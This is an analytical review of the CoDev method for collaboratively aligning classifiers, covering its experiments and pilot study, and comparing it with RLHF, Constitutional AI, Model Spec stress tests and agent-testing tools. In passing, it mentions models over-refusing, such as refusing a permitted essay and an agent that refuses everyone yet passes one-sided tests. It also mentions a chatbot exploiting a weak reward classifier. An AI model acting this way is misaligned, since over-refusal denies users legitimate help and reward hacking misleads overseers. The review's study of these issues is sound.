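In the fourth experiment, Khani and Ribeiro removed GPT-3 and tested disagreement as a way of choosing examples. CoDev selected examples for labelling from an existing pool. They compared it with random selection and with uncertainty sampling, a standard method that picks the examples the model is least sure about.

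Khani and Ribeiro began with one concept, the downward monotonicity of the sentences about cats and tuna. Their RoBERTa-Large inference model was 93.5% accurate on the base validation data but only 23.5% accurate on the concept. Guessing between the two labels would have scored about 50%, so the model was systematically wrong. Each method selected 50 examples per round, and CoDev selected its first batch at random. CoDev improved accuracy on the concept with fewer examples than the other two methods, and accuracy on the base data stayed constant.

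Khani and Ribeiro then taught several concepts at once. The inference model learned both downward monotonicity and upward monotonicity, in which a more general statement follows from a more specific one. A sentiment model trained on reviews of digital books learned four other Amazon categories: pet products, home, home improvement and wireless. The results are averages over ten runs, each with ten rounds of selection. "Worst" is the model's lowest accuracy on any one concept.

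| Method | Inference, average | Inference, worst | Amazon, average | Amazon, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 89.6% | 87.7% | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 91.6% | 90.6% | 87.9% | 85.9% |
| CoDev | 91.9% | 90.7% | 88.2% | 86.0% |

CoDev beat random selection by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points of accuracy on inference and by 0.6 to 0.7 on the Amazon reviews. Its lead over uncertainty sampling was only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Khani and Ribeiro don't report how much the ten runs varied, so that lead could be due to chance.

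Even if a lead of this size is real, it might come from how CoDev divided its labels among concepts rather than from better choices within each one. The two rival methods had to take equal numbers of examples from every concept in each round. CoDev apparently did not, so it could have used more of its labels on the concepts that needed them.

Uncertainty sampling doesn't require a separate model for each concept, so these results give little reason to train local models for someone who already has a pool of relevant examples. CoDev's intended users don't have such a pool. The most useful comparison for them would use uncertainty instead of disagreement to guide GPT-3, but Khani and Ribeiro don't report one.

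### The pilot study

A computer scientist and three people with no prior knowledge of AI used CoDev in the pilot. Each chose a concept in sentiment analysis or toxicity detection and worked through five to seven rounds.

One user taught a sentiment model about Islam. The global model correctly labelled all the seed examples, which included "Alice practices Islam" (neutral) and "Lewis is a terrorist" (negative), but both models made errors in the first round. The global model labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative, and the local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral. By the final rounds, the suggestions included "Alice prays for ISIS". For a user working on toxicity and gender, the examples progressed from "I'm a man" to "Men have caused most of the wars".

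All four users ended up with sentences they could not decide how to label. Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that CoDev had dealt with the clear cases and reached the edge of each concept. That may be right, but CoDev favours sentences on which two models disagree, and models are likely to disagree on ambiguous sentences at any stage. Users could therefore encounter such sentences while many clear errors remained elsewhere.

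The study didn't test the model on fresh, clear examples, which would have distinguished these explanations. The evidence of improvement is that the users said the model was better aligned with their concept. There was no control group, so it's unclear whether they would have done as well with AdaTest or by writing their own examples. Khani and Ribeiro call the study "very small" and present it as qualitative.

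*Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) shows that a controlled study of this kind was feasible at the time. It describes Weaver, a tool that helps people think of concepts to test. Twenty graduate students took part in 90-minute sessions, and the control condition was a version of AdaTest rebuilt with Weaver's interface. The results don't bear on CoDev, but the design separates the effect of Weaver's approach from the effect of a more convenient interface.

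### Several people and one model

None of the five experiments tested several people editing one model together. The interference experiment combines two concepts, but Khani and Ribeiro don't say that different people taught them. The fixed-pool experiment teaches up to four concepts at once without any users. No experiment follows a new user who finishes a concept, learns that it has damaged another user's work and has to repair the damage.

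The closest test comes from the TDG study by He and colleagues, which used CoDev's local models and stopping rule. Twelve participants each worked on a different cluster, two for sentiment and ten for inference. The researchers then pooled their data and trained a single model for each task.

Pooling everyone's data lowered average accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on the inference clusters was 64.9% with pooled data, compared with 65.0% when each cluster had its own model. For sentiment, it was 83.0% compared with 83.6%. Individual clusters changed more than the averages did. Of the ten inference clusters, five did better with the pooled data, three did worse and two stayed the same. One lost 11 points, its entire gain, although a few examples can make that much difference in clusters this small.

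Three of the inference clusters in the pooled model were no better than before, and He and colleagues report high interference among the inference clusters in a footnote. In their conclusion, however, they write that TDG improved every selected cluster "without interference". To limit interference, they used two original training examples for every one from a participant. They suggest that clusters can conflict because the same word plays different roles in them, as "American" might in reviews of technology and in comments on international relations.

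Khani and Ribeiro do not describe participants checking the pooled model against one another's clusters, which is the step in CoDev meant to catch interference between users. Their study therefore supports the claim that such interference is a real problem, but does not test CoDev's solution.

The generating and labelling procedure also seems to need a coherent set of examples to work from. When He and colleagues applied it to randomly chosen sentiment examples, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.9% on the difficult clusters and from 93.8% to 93.2% overall.

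### Code and replication

In the NeurIPS version, Khani and Ribeiro promised to release their code and data on GitHub. Neither a public release nor an independent replication appears to have followed. AdaTest, by contrast, is open source. Later work addresses related problems without testing CoDev itself. *Co-DETECT* (2025), for instance, uses one language model to flag texts that are hard to classify and another to group them into broader types. Ten people, including five co-authors on the paper, each tried it for about 45 minutes.

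Anyone repeating the CoDev experiments would have to fill in several details, because the paper doesn't specify which version of GPT-3 CoDev used, how many examples went into each prompt, what kind of network served as the local model, or how often CoDev sampled from the region of agreement. The biased-review experiment would be the easiest to repeat, since it needs only Amazon reviews, a generator and an automatic labeller. A modern language model could replace GPT-3, but a better generator might write varied reviews even without using disagreement, which makes the missing control condition more important.

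## How far does CoDev align a model with what many people want?

Khani and Ribeiro hope that people will one day develop language models the way they write Wikipedia or open-source software, with a large and varied group of contributors each adding what they know. They speculate that this would make models better and fairer. Contributors would need ways to express their knowledge and to check what a proposed change does to the model. Programmers already check changes to code with regression tests and the "diff", which lists every line a change alters.

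CoDev supplies rough versions of a regression test and a diff. The regression test is its check against other users' concepts. The diff is the set of sentences that the model labels differently before and after a change, which Khani and Ribeiro used to count broken and fixed examples. Unlike a programmer's diff, it is incomplete, because CoDev can only list changed sentences that GPT-3 happens to write. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes a similar aid for written instructions. Groups of experts draft a policy for a language model together, and after an edit they can regenerate the model's responses to all their test scenarios at once.

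### From "development" to "alignment"

The change of title from "development" to "alignment" is smaller than it looks, because the abstract of the preprint already used the phrase "collaborative model alignment". Khani and Ribeiro asked in the preprint whether the base model could already "solve" a concept, and in the NeurIPS version they ask whether it is "aligned" within the concept. Both words mean that the model's label matches the correct label for every text in the concept.

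The two versions differ more in how they treat disagreement between users. The preprint mentions literal disagreement, where two users want different labels for the same text, only among its limitations. The NeurIPS version distinguishes it from interference when it introduces the interference check, and says that CoDev handles only interference. Khani and Ribeiro also added a note accepting that in sentiment and toxicity tasks, the two tasks in their pilot study, a sentence can have several acceptable labels depending on the user.

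### One reward model or many local models

Khani and Ribeiro contrast CoDev with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF learns one reward function for everything, while CoDev learns a local model for each concept. CoDev also generates new inputs to help users work out what they want.

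Suppose two-thirds of raters find a joke about religion harmless and the rest find it offensive. A single reward model trained on all the ratings learns that the joke is mostly fine, and the information about who objected is lost. With CoDev, an objector's concept would have its own local model, and comparing it with the global model could show that the two disagree. But the finished classifier still gives every user one label from the global model, and the local models don't determine how that label should account for the objection.

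They also compare CoDev with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, and a language model criticizes and revises its own answers to follow them. The model also judges which answers follow the principles better, and those judgments replace human ratings in later training. Khani and Ribeiro describe this as pooling data from several "expert" models in different domains without dealing with interference. That description is imprecise because the method relies on written principles rather than a separate expert for each domain. Their concern about interference still applies, because training on one principle could weaken behaviour that another requires. They did not test CoDev against either method.

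### When two people want different labels

CoDev assumes that every text has one correct label. This is reasonable for sentences about cats and tuna but harder to defend for toxicity. One pilot user began by labeling "ISIS is violent" non-toxic and "Muslims are violent" toxic. By the final rounds, GPT-3 was suggesting a sentence that called the Quran a political manifesto. Two people could confidently give that sentence opposite labels.

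Khani and Ribeiro reply that CoDev can at least reveal such disputes, so that people could discuss them, vote, or adjust the model to reflect several perspectives. But whether a dispute is revealed depends on who does the labelling. Suppose Ana has taught the model that sentences like the one about the Quran are toxic, and Ben then teaches it that they are not. The check against Ana's local model turns up a new sentence on which the two models disagree. If Ana labels it toxic, her label contradicts Ben's data and someone can notice the conflict. If Ben does the repair, as the paper's main text suggests a newcomer should, he labels it non-toxic. His label is added to Ana's data set, which shifts her local model towards his view. The two models may soon agree again, without Ana learning that anything has changed.

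Voting would produce a single label and leave the minority with a model that is wrong by their standards. A model that reflects several views would need a different objective, because the current one assumes each text has one correct label. The local models could be a starting point, since each already approximates one person's answers. CoDev could show the labels from both Ana's and Ben's local models for a disputed text, although each model would have learned from only a few examples.

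### Whose wishes count

CoDev's objective gives each concept equal weight, which matters mainly when users' labels conflict, because otherwise a good enough model can satisfy everyone. Suppose we score the model on each concept by that user's own labels, and the disputed sentences make up half of Ana's concept but only a tenth of Ben's. Siding with Ana gives the better average score, since it makes the model wrong on 10% of Ben's concept rather than 50% of Ana's. Ana therefore has an advantage because her concept is more concentrated on the disputed sentences. She could gain further by splitting her concept into several, since each would get as much weight as Ben's.

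A low average error can also hide a high error rate for one user. If a model is wrong 2%, 2% and 20% of the time for three users, its average error is 8%, so it scores better under CoDev's objective than a model that is wrong 9% of the time for everyone. The second model would score better if the objective were to minimize the highest error rate. Khani and Ribeiro report worst-case accuracy in one experiment, but their objective doesn't use it.

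Khani and Ribeiro also acknowledge that CoDev doesn't filter the values people teach it, so a malicious user could build harmful behaviour into the model. The interference check could make the damage harder to repair. If someone has taught the model that insults against a group are harmless, a later user who corrects this will appear to have broken an existing concept. Wikipedia's editors can reverse a bad edit, and the maintainers of an open-source project can refuse a contribution, but CoDev has no equivalent step. Deleting the malicious user's data and retraining the model might work, but someone would need the authority to decide that.

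Collaborative projects also depend on who is willing to keep contributing. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts who helped the team grew tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to write evaluation criteria and worried about having their knowledge embedded in training data. CoDev's users don't have to write formal criteria, but they do have to complete repeated rounds of labelling, and perhaps more whenever somebody else's concept interferes with theirs.

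### What the generator shows people

Khani and Ribeiro argue that GPT-3's biases won't spread to the trained model because people, not GPT-3, supply the labels. This is only partly reassuring because people can't label sentences that GPT-3 never writes, so GPT-3 still influences what the model learns.

The pilot study offers a possible example. The user working on sentiment and Islam began with sentences that included "Marco goes to the mosque". All three suggestions that Khani and Ribeiro print from the final rounds concern extremism or ISIS. GPT-3 may simply have produced sentences similar to the user's own, which had included "Lewis is a terrorist", and CoDev is designed to find sentences on which the models disagree. Even so, a user who spends the later rounds on ISIS has less time for sentences about fasting or weddings.

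Khani and Ribeiro concede that a biased generator makes more work for some users. If GPT-3 associates a religion with violence, someone teaching a concept about that religion may have to label more examples than someone teaching a concept without such a bias. The extra work would therefore tend to fall on people whose groups the generator is already biased against. They also accept that CoDev may not help with concepts for which the generator lacks data, such as those in languages with little text available for training.

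### From labels to written replies

All of CoDev's experiments involved choosing a label, whereas a chatbot has to write a reply. In the NeurIPS version, Khani and Ribeiro briefly suggest a way to extend CoDev to chatbots, but they did not build or test it. A user would mark whether replies fit a concept, such as "don't recommend a drug dose". A local classifier would learn those judgments, and its scores would help train the chatbot. This would resemble RLHF with a separate reward model for each concept.

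Someone would have to decide how to combine the rewards. If they were averaged, a reply that scores 1 on nine concepts and 0 on the tenth would get 0.9 and beat a reply that scores 0.85 on all ten, so the chatbot would learn to ignore one user's concept. Because training rewards any high-scoring reply, the chatbot might also learn to produce replies that a classifier trained on a few dozen examples mistakenly scores highly.

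Disagreements would also be harder to find. CoDev could look for replies that the chatbot writes and a local classifier rejects, but it would have more trouble finding good replies that the chatbot wrongly avoids, because the chatbot would rarely write them.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method from 2024 called Rule Based Rewards. It breaks written guidelines into yes-or-no statements such as "contains profanity", then combines the answers into a reward using explicit ranking rules. The rules' writers decide in advance which considerations take priority, a decision that CoDev's proposed extension leaves open.

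### The same difficulties in current models

AI companies now write long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, about how their chatbots should behave. Three recent projects, none of which cites CoDev, deal with conflicts in such rules, public input on them, and tests of whether a system follows them.

Zhang and colleagues looked for conflicts between 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They paired values at random and had language models write requests that set one against the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's IT costs. The researchers collected answers from twelve models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of over 300,000 requests.

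They then had three language models judge whether five OpenAI models had followed the Model Spec. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. For example, under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also withhold dangerous information. For some requests, a model will break one of these rules whether it helps or refuses. Extra training examples can't resolve that conflict until someone decides which rule should take priority.

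Disagreement between models thus pointed to faulty rules, much as CoDev uses disagreement to find the parts of a concept that a model hasn't learned. Agreement could be misleading, as it can in CoDev. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider a breach of the Model Spec's rule about presenting views from across the opinion spectrum. Some of these verdicts depend on interpretation, since any two of the judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. The researchers also designed the scenarios to force conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts.

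For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each one. A model applying the Model Spec ranked the same responses and agreed with people about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

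Unlike CoDev, this process has a gatekeeper, which offers some protection against malicious contributors but leaves the final decision to the company. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. It focused on preferences the crowd shared and left disagreements for future research, though it suggests that models could eventually have several sets of default behaviour, each reflecting different values. It also acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the answers, much as GPT-3 influences what CoDev's users see. Participants had to be able to read English.

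*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that act for customers, such as an airline's booking agent. It builds on ideas from software testing and cites Ribeiro's earlier tools CheckList and AdaTest. Each condition in a company's policy divides requests into two groups that the agent must treat differently. For instance, a bank's agent may change an account only if the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. AdaT² talks to an agent, extracts such conditions from the agent's replies and writes tests for them. It relies on the agent following its policy most of the time. It also takes the policy as given, so the question of whose wishes the policy should reflect doesn't arise.

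To see whether the tests could catch unwanted changes, Lin and colleagues made eight faulty versions of an airline agent and eight of a retail agent, each with one altered passage in its policy. The tests detected all eight airline faults and four of the eight retail faults. But across four kinds of business, the tests covered both sides of only about 7% to 21% of the boundaries they reached. One-sided tests can miss the kind of shortcut that CoDev tries to prevent. For example, if the tests for the bank's rule include only customers who give too few details, an agent that refuses everyone will pass.
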